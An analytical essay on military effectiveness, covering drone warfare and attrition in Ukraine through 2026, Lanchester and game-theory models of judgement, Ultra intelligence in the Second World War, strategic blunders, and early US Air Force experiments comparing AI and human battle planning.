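In the spring of 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable from a spool. The cable carries the signals, so there is no radio link to jam. It also adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range. CSIS puts that range at up to 10 kilometres, although later models fly further. Russian units used these drones heavily in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukraine had entered in August 2024. The drones hit trucks on the main Ukrainian supply road over the winter, and in March 2025 Ukraine lost Sudzha, the largest town it held there. The drones were only part of the reason for the loss, because Russia also had more troops in Kursk, including North Koreans. By that spring Ukraine had large numbers of its own fibre-optic drones.

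Automated guidance is another way to counter jamming. The pilot picks a target while the radio link works, and a computer on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers for the last part of the flight. Both armies were trying this by 2024, and Ukraine ordered tens of thousands of these systems in 2025. The dates in the table are approximate because each army tested new drones in small numbers before using them widely.

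| Type of drone | First user | When the other side caught up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Ukraine, second half of 2022 | Second half of 2023, with its own drones and more jammers | About a year |
| Fibre-optic | Russia, spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | About a year |
| Automated in final flight | Both, from about 2024 | – | No clear lead |

A new frequency was thus useful for weeks and a new kind of drone for about a year. HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had a similar history. Ukraine received it in June 2022 and used it to disrupt Russian supplies. By August 2023, Biddle wrote in Military Times, Russia was routinely jamming the satellite signals that guide HIMARS rockets.

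Soldiers also used simpler defences, which work against drones that jammers cannot stop. They hung nets over roads, and the Hoover Institution describes armoured vehicles with steel mesh screens and explosive armour. As drones got better at finding vehicles, some Russian units began carrying supplies on donkeys and horses.

### Why a much larger Russian army gained so little

Russia also adapted by enlarging its army. *A Return to Mass* (Whisler and Kofman, 2026) explains how it did this and why the extra soldiers achieved so little. The table is based on their account.

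| Date | Russian force in and around Ukraine | How it usually attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | About 200,000 | Reinforced battalions with armoured vehicles |
| December 2023 | 617,000 | Assault companies and detachments |
| 2024 | About 700,000 by the middle of the year | Groups of six to eight men on foot |
| 2025 | About 700,000 | One or two men at a time |

President Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and Russia has since recruited about 1.3 million paid volunteers. These 1.6 million people added only about 500,000 to the force in Ukraine. Some of the others went to units elsewhere, such as those opposite Finland, but most probably replaced losses. By 2025 Russia was recruiting about 35,000 soldiers a month and losing about as many killed or seriously wounded.

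Russia had the larger army but could not attack in large groups. Ukrainian drone crews could see troops gathering and hit them before they reached their own front line. Mines and prepared defences slowed those who got further, and artillery and more drones then killed many of them. Russian commanders therefore split platoons into single soldiers and pairs, who tried to walk past Ukrainian positions and meet up behind them. Some got through, but too few could follow them to hold the ground or push on. A brigade of several thousand might spend weeks trying to take a village or two with a tiny fraction of its strength in action at any moment, and only that fraction counts in Lanchester's equations.

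Whisler and Kofman also blame Russian decisions. The general staff sent most new units straight into attacks all along the front instead of building a reserve, and gave worn-out units little time to retrain. The steady supply of recruits may have made senior commanders complacent. A smaller and better-trained Russian army might have done more, so drones and mines do not fully explain why this one was stopped.

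According to CNA (2025), an American research organisation, Russian military writers accept that their army has failed at fast armoured attacks, but blame technology for creating a "transparent battlefield" where the enemy sees and hits any large formation. Part of their solution is a bigger army. Russia has already tripled its force without restoring movement, so a further increase is unlikely to help unless Russia can first suppress enemy drones.

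Troop numbers also mattered. The reservists Russia mobilized in 2022 were poorly trained, but they helped stop the Ukrainian advance and probably saved Russia from defeat. Even with its drones, Ukraine has also needed a very large infantry force, and it has been short of men for most of the war.

### Precise mass in practice

Ukraine offset much of Russia's advantage in soldiers partly by using large numbers of drones. Horowitz, a guest on CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine*, calls such weapons "precise mass". They do not fit neatly into a contest between quality and quantity, because an FPV drone is better than an unguided shell at hitting a moving vehicle, but a single drone makes very little difference.

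Ukraine's drone production capacity grew from about 5,000 in 2022 to a projected 7 million in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025 and plans to make 7 million in 2026. In July 2026, however, NATO's deputy commander expected it to build more than 5 million that year (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). The 7 million figure is a target or a capacity that Ukraine can reach only with enough money and parts, so 5 million is the safer estimate of actual output.

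Russia also makes millions of drones. In 2025 it formed new drone regiments and dozens of smaller drone units, and expanded an elite formation called Rubicon, which Whisler and Kofman consider effective. They add that the new units often took experienced pilots from the infantry brigades that needed them.

Drones help a defender most. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, says in the Center for the National Interest's *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)* that one well-trained drone crew can hold off an advancing platoon or even a company, which could be a hundred soldiers or more. He adds that drones do not replace artillery shells, because shells are much more destructive.

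### Territory and losses in late 2026

Russia gained about 4,800 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and its advance then faltered. In March 2026 Ukraine said it had retaken more ground than it lost, for the first time in three years, according to Wells and Kryzhanivska (2026). Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which reports the findings of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), puts Russian gains in October at about 140 square kilometres and losses at 167. October was the second month in a row that Russia lost ground overall.

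Sources disagree about whether Russia gained or lost territory in November. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026), published by the Ukrainian site DSnews, reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres and that Russia suffered a net loss. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) also counts net Russian territorial losses in each of the six weeks to 30 November.

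The sources probably disagree because they differ in how they count ground that a few Russian soldiers have entered but do not control. ISW counts such areas separately, and in October the two counts differed by about 49 square kilometres. The November estimates differ by about 108 square kilometres, equal to a strip less than 100 metres wide along the roughly 1,200-kilometre front, and all three are consistent with a front that barely moved.

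Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces had retaken more than 1,200 square kilometres in 2026 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026*, 2026). That is about 1 percent of the territory Russia occupies, and the figure does not subtract what Russia took elsewhere.

Russia now suffers many more casualties for each square kilometre it captures. Ukraine's general staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October, a record at the time, and 68,104 in November. Ukraine has a reason to exaggerate these figures, but if they are right, Russia lost about 390 soldiers per square kilometre in October and about 350 in November. In 2025, at a rate of 35,000 casualties a month, it lost fewer than 90 per square kilometre. Ukraine publishes little about its own casualties, so outsiders cannot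 calculate a reliable ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties.

At the start of November, Russia still held the initiative mainly around Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, where it had launched about 30 assaults a day since August. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) adds that Russian troops had been fighting inside Kostiantynivka, another town in the region, for over a year without taking it. Ukraine had the initiative in three other sectors. Jomini of the West judges that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength, but Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November either.

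### Biddle's argument that armies adapt

Biddle argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine involved some new tools but produced mostly familiar results. He noted that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with in a year and a half, while Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone. Few people concluded from the German losses that the tank was obsolete.

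Biddle's second comparison was between artillery in different wars. He assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used Ukraine's estimate of the total. On that basis, Ukrainian guns, with drones finding many of their targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He described this as steady growth of about 0.05 a year, though the increase was about 0.04 a year between the world wars and 0.06 since. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign of a sudden jump in these figures.

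Biddle's explanation was that soldiers had adapted by dispersing and hiding, as in what he calls the modern system. Whisler and Kofman's account of the Russians dispersing in response to drones supports this.

The 2023 offensive also fits his view. CNAS (2023) attributed its difficulties to deep Russian defences, fierce counterattacks, late deliveries of Western weapons and poorly coordinated Ukrainian assaults, rather than to drones, which some analysts thought had made attacks almost impossible. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Kursk, where the border defences were thin, and within a week Ukraine claimed about 1,000 square kilometres. Attackers could therefore still move quickly against a shallow defence, even though both sides had plenty of drones by then.

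Later events weakened his evidence about weapons. A brigade commander cited on ChinaTalk estimated that artillery caused 90 percent of casualties in the summer of 2023, but that drones later caused 80 percent. The Reset's *Drone Wars* dates this change to the following eighteen months and calls it a rupture. It also applies the 90 percent figure to the whole war, although the figure may come from that one commander. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a broader estimate that links 70 percent of the war's casualties to drones. Casualties per shell are therefore a much less useful measure of the war now than they were in 2023.

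A rough version of Biddle's calculation still gives drones a casualty rate close to that of shells. If Russia lost about 420,000 soldiers in 2025 and drones caused 70 percent of those losses, drones caused about 294,000. Ukraine made about 4 million drones that year, which works out to about seven casualties per hundred drones made, slightly fewer than Biddle's eight per hundred shells. The comparison is crude, because many drones only carry cameras or never reach a unit, but it suggests that the change lay more in the supply of cheap weapons than in how deadly each one was.

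The tank comparison has held up less well, because by 2025 Russia had largely stopped attacking with armoured vehicles. An army that keeps its tanks under cover will lose few of them, so a low loss rate can mean that tanks have become too vulnerable to use.

Dispersal also had a drawback that Biddle's 2023 article did not emphasise. Russian infiltrators in 2025 used an idea similar to Germany's in March 1918, but larger units could not follow them because drones could reach the roads and assembly areas to their rear. Biddle could reply that the Russians were badly trained and had little support, and so did not use the full modern system. That reply is hard to test because no well-trained army has attempted a major attack against a defence with this much depth and this many drones.

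### Arguments that drones have transformed war

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argued in an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars are fought. He cites the trouble Iran's drones gave American and Gulf forces as evidence that better-equipped forces will face the same problem. Those were mostly long-range drones aimed at bases and cities, so they offer little evidence about whether a Western army could advance against FPV drones.

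Kasapoğlu (2026) argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that an army must now wear down the enemy's sensors, jammers, guns and supply lines before it can advance. He also thinks drones let small formations achieve far more than their numbers would suggest. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that challenges the traditional rule of concentrating forces. Davis draws on Lanchester's laws to explain this effect, but those laws have a poor record on past battles.

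Some Ukrainian attacks support Kasapoğlu's view. *Drone Assault and the Future of Maneuver in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Nastenko and Kofman, 2026) discusses a Ukrainian assault regiment that pairs a small infantry force with a large drone component and has fought from Kupiansk to Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's gains in 2026 suggest that such methods can retake ground, though so far only slowly.

The dispute over whether drones have brought about a military revolution depends partly on the definition. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* considers the claims for drones exaggerated. It defines a revolution as a combination of new technology, new ways of using it and new organisations that makes a force dramatically more effective against a particular enemy. Ukraine has all three, including a separate drone branch created in 2024. Its defence has also become much more effective,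 judging by its ability to hold a long front against a larger army. If a revolution must also make quick victories possible, as German armoured divisions did in 1940, neither side has achieved one.

### Drones as substitutes for missing forces

Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, takes a third position in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026). He argues that Ukraine uses drones to replace the artillery and infantry it lacks, and that drones have produced a stalemate because they cannot take and hold ground. He compares them to the tanks of 1916, which became much more useful once armies learned to combine them with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

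Salinas and LeVay wrote in 2025 that drones were revolutionary, but in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026) they think drones look decisive because Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft. In their view, a capable army with strong air power would overrun or bomb the drone crews, so drones would still be dangerous but would not control the battlefield. They concede that Western analysts, themselves included, may be judging Russia by an outdated standard if attrition is becoming normal.

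Events in 2026 partly support Carter. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* says the Ukrainian army's improvement comes less from drones alone than from better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. Ukraine began to recover ground as this coordination improved.

But substitution does not explain why Russia, which began the war with far more guns and aircraft than Ukraine, also made drones central to its army. Salinas and LeVay can answer that Russia never won control of the air, so its aircraft could not do what drones now do. Their claim about a more capable army is still a prediction, because no such army has fought a ground war against drones on this scale.

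### Which side can keep fighting

By November 2025, Biddle described the war mainly as a contest of endurance. In an interview with Saada, Thotli and colleagues (2025) in *Office Hours @ TMP*, he said that Putin probably expects to outlast Ukraine's foreign supporters, after which Ukraine would have to accept worse terms. He also warned that defences against cheap drones must also be cheap. Cheap defences have a short range, so a country needs a huge number of them to cover a long border.

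A year later, Russia seemed less able to outlast Ukraine. Russia aimed to recruit 409,000 soldiers in 2026, or about 34,000 a month, and by July it was not on track. If Ukraine's casualty counts are accurate, Russia lost at least 20,000 more soldiers than it recruited in October and 34,000 more in November. The November shortfall would be almost 5 percent of its force in Ukraine, though the shortfall is smaller if some of the wounded return to duty. Russia has also had to keep raising its bonuses for recruits, but Putin could order another mobilisation, as he did in 2022. Ukraine is also short of soldiers and still depends on foreign money and weapons.

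## Better judgement as a source of military superiority

A rival cannot buy or copy good decisions as it can new weapons. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have needed about a year to catch up with each other's new drones. Even when both sides' forces are fixed, one commander may choose better than the other where, when and whether to fight. How much those choices help depends heavily on how many mistakes the opponent makes.

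### Beating a divided enemy in sequence

Lanchester's square law gives one estimate of what a good decision can be worth. Suppose G green units face R red units of the same quality. Red has split into N equal groups, and green stays together and fights them one at a time. During each fight, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant. Beating the first group, which has R/N units, therefore leaves green with G₁ units, where

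G₁² = G² − (R/N)²

Each later group costs green the same amount, so after the last one

G_N² = G² − N(R/N)² = G² − R²/N

Red's fighting strength has fallen from R² to R²/N. Green wins if R is less than √N times G. MacKay derives the same N-fold reduction for troops of unequal quality, and calls it a classic military maxim that a commander should almost never divide his forces.

With N = 4, green can beat a force up to twice its own size. If 1,000 green units fight 1,800 red ones in a single battle, red wins with about 1,500 left. If red instead arrives in four groups of 450, green has 893 units left after the first fight, 771 after the second, 626 after the third and 436 at the end. To win the single battle, green's units would have to be more than 3.2 times as effective as red's.

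This works only while red stays divided. If red's last two groups join after the first two have lost, 900 red units meet 771 green ones and win. Green also has to stay together. MacKay points out that if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one big battle. A competent enemy keeps its groups close enough to help one another, or retreats until they have joined. Moltke's armies were far apart when they entered Bohemia in 1866, but they escaped defeat because Benedek did not attack them separately.

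The square law also exaggerates the gain. Under the linear law, green loses the same number of units whether red's groups come together or one by one, so fighting them separately gains nothing. With Osipov's exponent of 1.5, green could beat a force about 1.6 times its size instead of twice. With Hartley's 0.70, fighting the groups separately would be a disadvantage. Since the square law fits past battles badly, √N is probably close to the most a commander could hope for.

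### Choosing where to concentrate

A commander facing several enemy groups has to decide how many troops to send against each. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, solve this problem for an enemy whose positions are known and fixed. If the aim is to destroy as many enemy units as possible under the square law, the best plan is to send each battlefield either exactly enough troops to wipe out the enemy there or none at all, with at most one exception that gets a number in between.

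Suppose 600 units face two enemy groups of 500, all of equal quality. If the commander sends 300 against each group, each force destroys 100 enemies, or 200 in total. If he sends 500 against one group and 100 against the other, they destroy about 510 in total. The commander loses all 600 units either way, but the second plan destroys more than two and a half times as many enemies.

The best plan also depends on the commander's aim, so a commander who calculates perfectly can still do badly by pursuing the wrong one. Slavík and Švígler show that an army able to win on one battlefield may destroy more of the enemy by attacking on another, where it will lose. A commander who wants to win as many battles as possible should instead start with the battlefields that need the fewest troops.

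Finding the best plan is hard when there are many battlefields, because the number of combinations doubles with each added battlefield. The problem is NP-hard, and nobody has found an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem. Slavík and Švígler give an exact method that is practical when the forces consist of a moderate number of whole units, so a staff with ordinary computers could handle many cases. The assumption that the enemy stays where it is seems much more limiting than the difficulty of the computation.

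Military analysts often use a game called Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) compares a force made of many small units with one that can only move in large blocks. The more divisible force could exploit gaps in the other's deployment, but this advantage shrank as the forces grew. It persisted at every size when the forces had several capabilities and the battlefields responded to them differently. This result suggests that good judgement is worth more to an army that can easily divide and recombine its forces.

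### Attacking an opponent who randomises

A simpler game separates the value of judgement from the value of information. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough troops to be strong in only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Attack in the north | Attack in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Defender strong in the north | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Defender strong in the south | 0.8 | 0.2 |

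Suppose the defender is strong in the north with probability q. An attack in the north then succeeds with probability 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q), or 0.8 − 0.6q. An attack in the south succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. If the defender tosses a coin, q is 0.5 and both attacks have a 0.5 chance of success. No attacker, human or machine, can do better without learning how the coin landed. Game theorists call this deliberate randomising a mixed strategy.

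Now suppose the defender is strong in the north 70 percent of the time. An attack in the north succeeds with probability 0.38 and one in the south with probability 0.62. An attacker who notices the habit and attacks in the south gains 0.12 over the coin-tossing case. This gain comes from judgement, since the attacker still does not know where the defender is strong on the day. An attacker who does know, perhaps from a decoded message, succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever the defender's habits are.

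Partial information is worth more than none but less than complete information. If a spy's report is right three times out of four and the attacker follows it, the chance of success against a defender who chooses by coin toss is 0.65. This is slightly higher than the chance of success from recognising the 70 percent habit.

Habits are hard to detect in war because comparable decisions are rare. If a defender tosses a fair coin to decide whether to be strong in the north or the south, it will choose the north at least seven times out of ten in about 17 percent of cases, so an attacker could easily see a habit where there is none. Acting on a habit is also risky, because the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.2 if the defender expects the attack in the south and moves its troops there.

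Better weapons, by contrast, give the attacker an advantage in this game that the defender cannot undo by randomising. If they raise the attacker's chances from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.6 when the defender chooses by coin toss. The defender would need to copy the weapons or find a countermeasure, which usually takes longer than changing a plan.

The game understates the value of judgement in one respect, because it limits the attacker to two fixed options. A good commander may think of a third, as the Germans did in 1940 when they chose the Ardennes. *Regaining Strategic Competence* (Krepinevich and Watts, 2009) defines strategy largely as finding or creating an asymmetry that one's own side can exploit. If the defender has never considered the third route and has left it weak, the attacker gets 0.8 without any secret information. But this advantage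 too depends on a mistake by the defender, who may be able to correct it in time if they have reserves in a central position.

### Midway and Crete

Two battles of the Second World War show how much a defender can gain from knowing the enemy's plan. In May 1942 American codebreakers learned that the Japanese navy intended to attack Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, so Admiral Chester Nimitz had three aircraft carriers waiting nearby. Japan had more carriers and better planes, according to *Reviving the old one-man spy game* (Fulford, 2003).

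The Japanese commander, Admiral Yamamoto, had spread this larger fleet across the ocean. Two of his carriers were attacking the Aleutian Islands, far to the north, and his battleships were hundreds of miles behind the four carriers that approached Midway. The Americans had more planes in the battle than those four carriers did, counting the aircraft based on the atoll. The codebreakers had let the weaker fleet meet part of the stronger one, as in the example of the divided red army.

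Luck still mattered a great deal. On 4 June American torpedo bombers attacked first and lost most of their aircraft without scoring a hit. Dive bombers, one group of which was running low on fuel after a long search, then found the Japanese carriers and destroyed three of them in about five minutes. Japan lost its fourth carrier later that day, and the Americans lost one. The historian Raymond Carr thinks the battle could have gone either way. In the terms of the game, the codebreakers may have raised the chance of success to about 0.8, but they could not ensure that the bombs hit. Without the codebreakers, though, the American carriers would probably have been too far away to fight.

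Carr adds that Yamamoto expected American industry to win the war eventually, so Midway brought that victory sooner. The construction figures support this view. Even if the Americans had lost all three carriers at Midway, they would have replaced them many times over by 1944.

A year earlier, the defenders of Crete knew even more about the coming attack but still lost. British codebreakers had decoded full details of the German plan in good time. The German airborne troops who landed on 20 May 1941 suffered heavy losses and failed to capture an airfield on the first day. That night a New Zealand battalion commander, who had lost contact with some of his companies, withdrew from the hill above the airfield at Maleme. German aircraft began landing reinforcements there the next day, and by 1 June Germany held the island.

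Sheppard's review of *Intelligence in War* concludes that the Germans outfought the British on Crete. That is fair but incomplete. Many of the defenders had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, and the Germans controlled the air. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence, also kept troops on the coast to meet a landing from the sea. Historians disagree about whether he misunderstood a decoded message or felt unable to act on it without revealing the source.

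*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) argues that the information still helped by turning the German success into a Pyrrhic victory. About 4,000 German soldiers were dead or missing, and Hitler never again attempted an airborne invasion on that scale.

### How much Ultra shortened the war

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, many of which were broken at Bletchley Park. Harry Hinsley worked there during the war and later wrote the official history of British intelligence. According to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he thought Ultra had shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two, but he rejected the idea that it won the war. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without it as far as anyone knows,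 and by December the United States had also entered the war.

Hinsley's strongest evidence comes from the Atlantic. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German submarines sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley Park then began reading the German navy's Enigma messages almost as quickly as the Germans sent them, and the British steered convoys away from the submarines. Sinkings fell to an average of 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that the rerouting saved about 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of submarines.

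In this case, better information substituted for a larger force. Britain had few escorts at the time, but convoys that avoided submarines did not need them. Ultra also helped the British sink supply ships bound for North Africa, and Germany responded by sending 21 submarines, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean.

The Germans reduced or cancelled the Allies' codebreaking advantage several times, often without knowing it existed. From early 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic used a new Enigma key that Bletchley Park could not read until December. By March 1943 so many submarines were at sea that convoys could no longer avoid them, even with decoded messages. The Allies defeated them that spring with more escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar, and Ultra helped direct these forces to their targets. In the Mediterranean, German aircraft neutralised the British base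 on Malta, which made the decoded shipping messages useless for a time. Between January and June 1942 the Germans were also reading the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo.

In August 1942, Ultra gave the British the exact plan for an attack at Alam Halfa by Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. They did not defeat him in the field, but he gave up after two days because the British, again guided by Ultra, had sunk ships carrying 41 percent of the fuel sent to him in the second half of August. Hinsley considers Ultra less important at El Alamein that October than the British superiority of about 5:1 in tanks and aircraft. He also finds it surprising that such a well-informed army failed to cut off Rommel's retreat.

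The estimate of one or two years depends on a longer chain of reasoning. Hinsley argues that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and German submarines would have delayed the build-up of Allied forces. The invasion of Normandy might then have had to wait until 1946. By then Germany would have finished its coastal defences and had new submarines and jet aircraft in service.

But a later invasion would not necessarily have delayed Germany's defeat. The Soviet army might have reached Berlin anyway, and the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945. Hinsley raises both possibilities and says nobody can know what would have happened. His evidence on ships and fuel is much firmer than any estimate of how many years the codebreaking saved. The official history of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, also concludes that people have overstated Bletchley's role in shortening the war,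 according to The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’*.

The military historian John Keegan was more sceptical about intelligence in general. In *Intelligence in War* (2003), he used Midway, Crete and other cases to argue that it helps commanders only at the margin. He wrote that in combat "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". Warner, in a review of the book, replies that hardly any historian of intelligence thinks otherwise. Warner also objects that Keegan discusses intelligence for generals and admirals but leaves out the kind that helps governments decide on policy.

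Hinsley and Keegan disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that an army has to fight well enough to use what it knows. Keegan's argument is strongest for single battles such as Crete, where the troops had days to act and the result depended on one hill, while Hinsley's is strongest for supply campaigns lasting months, in which a small advantage on each voyage adds up.

### Strategic errors and tactical skill

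A government with good intelligence about its enemies can still choose the wrong war. In the *Introduction* to a new edition of *Military Effectiveness*, Murray and Millett (2012) recall proposing a comparative study of armed forces to Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon official, in 1982. The resulting 21 case studies covered the two world wars and the years between them, and assessed each power at the political, strategic, operational and tactical levels.

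Millett and Murray concluded that making the right political and strategic decisions matters more than making the right operational and tactical ones. An army can correct mistakes in tactics and operations during a war, but it may never recover from a strategic mistake. Soldiers fight often and soon learn what gets them killed, whereas a government may decide only once whether to attack another great power, and by the time the results are clear it cannot take the decision back.

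The main example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The navy's staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Sinkings passed that level in the spring, but Britain introduced convoys and kept fighting, and the United States declared war in April. Meanwhile, a revolution that began in March was weakening Russia, one of Germany's most important enemies. If Germany had waited a few months, it might have faced a much weaker coalition. Instead, it brought the United States into the war, and American troops helped to decide the outcome in 1918.

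The errors of the Second World War were larger. Krepinevich and Watts estimate that Germany mobilised 12.5 million people during the war, the British Commonwealth 6.2 million, the Soviet Union 25 million and the United States 14.9 million. In early 1941, Germany was fighting only the British Commonwealth and had about twice its manpower. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in June and declared war on the United States in December. These three opponents together mobilised 46.1 million people, 3.7 times as many as Germany.

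German tactical skill could not make up for the Allies' larger numbers. Dupuy estimated that German troops were about 1.2 times as effective as the Western Allies and, at Kursk, 2.4 times as effective as Soviet troops. Dividing each opponent's manpower by those figures gives the equivalent of about 28 million German soldiers, more than twice what Germany had. The calculation is crude, since the Allies also fought Japan, Germany had allies too, and nobody mobilised all these people at once. But even if Dupuy's figures were far off, the Allies would still have had the advantage.

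Krepinevich and Watts compare Hitler's decisions with those of the British and Americans from 1942 to 1945. Hitler started the war without fully mobilising Germany's economy, underestimated American industry, and repeatedly forbade retreats that would have saved troops. The Allies agreed to defeat Germany before Japan, and postponed the invasion of France until their armies had more experience and had won control of the air. Some of their later campaigns in Italy and southern France largely wasted effort, but Krepinevich and Watts find no major Allied blunder.

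Krepinevich and Watts attribute much of the difference between the Allies and Germany to how each side made decisions. Roosevelt, Churchill and their chief military advisers, George Marshall and Alan Brooke, argued over every major plan, and none of the four could overrule the other three, whereas Hitler could overrule all his generals. This explanation is plausible, but the period they chose makes the Allies look better. A comparison that began in 1939 would include the failed Allied plan in France, the failed British expedition to Greece and the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Krepinevich and Watts call strategy a major factor in Germany's defeat but not the only one, and they warn that such cases establish correlations more than causes.

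Britain's record also doesn't fit a simple rule that the better strategist wins. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* reports that the historians in Millett and Murray's project graded each power from A to F, and that Britain got mostly Ds for strategy and tactics. Yet Britain was on the winning side in both wars. Evidently, a country can survive a good deal of bad judgement if it has strong allies and an opponent that makes worse mistakes.

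### Telling bad judgement from bad luck

Historians who evaluate strategy know who won, so they may mistake bad luck for bad judgement. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts considers ten reasons to doubt that strategy works. For example, leaders may be unable to predict the costs and results of their choices, and the enemy's responses can upset even the best plan. He ultimately defends strategy, but thinks that what works in one war may fail in a similar-looking one. Krepinevich and Watts reply that many of these doubts hold strategists to an impossible standard, since a strategy only has to be better than the opponent's, not the best possible.

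Friedman and Zeckhauser propose a fairer test, which they call relative foresight. It compares how well decision-makers anticipated the consequences of their choices with how well other people did at the time with similar information. Leaders showed poor judgement if they ignored an accurate warning, but they may only have been unlucky if they made a mistake that nearly everyone made.

By this test, Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 looks bad. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had warned for months that it would bring the United States into the war. The invasion of the Soviet Union is a less clear case, because in June 1941 many British and American officials shared Hitler's most disastrous prediction, that the Soviet army would collapse within weeks or months. His declaration of war on the United States that December is harder to excuse, since the Soviet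 army was by then counterattacking outside Moscow.

This leaves fewer cases that clearly support Millett and Murray, but the reason for their conclusion still stands. A strategic decision can change which countries are fighting, and Germany's decisions of 1941 altered the balance of forces more than any weapon used in either world war before the atomic bomb.

### Avoiding blunders and forcing a win

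The evidence that better strategic judgement gives a lasting advantage is stronger than the evidence that better weapons do. Near-peers countered gas, tanks and fighter aircraft within months or a few years. A bad strategic decision can harm the side that made it for the rest of a war, and its opponent does not have to renew its advantage each time that side adapts.

Judgement may also be harder to copy than a weapon. Watts (2008) argues in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* that tactical problems usually have definite solutions, which soldiers can learn through realistic training. He expects the American advantage from such training to shrink as guided weapons and automation do more of the work. Strategic problems are open-ended, and success in one war is a poor guide to the next. Krepinevich and Watts claim that most people either have the necessary mental skills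 by their early twenties or never acquire them. Part of their evidence is research on how the brain solves puzzles, which is a weak basis for conclusions about planning wars. If they are right, a rival could not train good strategists quickly, but a state would also struggle to keep its own advantage when a gifted leader died or left office.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns the harm done by bad decisions rather than the gains from brilliant ones. A state can avoid many blunders on its own, for example by not attacking another great power, keeping a reserve and listening to officials who disagree. But to win through superior judgement, it usually also needs its opponent to make a mistake.

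In the game of north and south, an attacker who tosses a coin succeeds with probability 0.5, however clever the defender is, and a defender who tosses a coin limits the attacker to the same probability. Each side can therefore avoid being outguessed without understanding the other, but neither can improve its odds unless the other departs from the coin toss or lets its choice leak. A side with much weaker forces can guarantee itself only a lower probability of success. Perfect judgement would prevent it from doing worse than its forces allow, but it could still lose.

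The Claremont Review of Books claims that the side that makes fewer mistakes and learns from them faster wins every war. This is too strong, since a small country can make no mistakes and still lose to a large one, but it is more plausible between near-peers. Even then, a side that only avoids mistakes may wait a long time for its opponent to make one. By Krepinevich and Watts's account, the Western Allies made few serious strategic errors from 1942. They also had excellent intelligence, larger economies and an opponent who blundered repeatedly, and the Soviet army was fighting most of Germany's troops, yet they still needed more than three years to win.

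## Whether AI with better judgement would beat an equal force

No two armies with equal numbers, weapons and factories have yet fought a war in which one side's artificial intelligence planned better and faster than the other side's human staff. Researchers have measured only parts of the advantage: how quickly software writes workable plans, how officers behave when a language model advises them, how fast AI can supply targets, and how well it predicts events.

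### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran the DASH experiments in Las Vegas, comparing human crews with AI planning tools that software teams had only two weeks to build. In DASH 2, both had to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the human rate. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so it would take an expert to find them.

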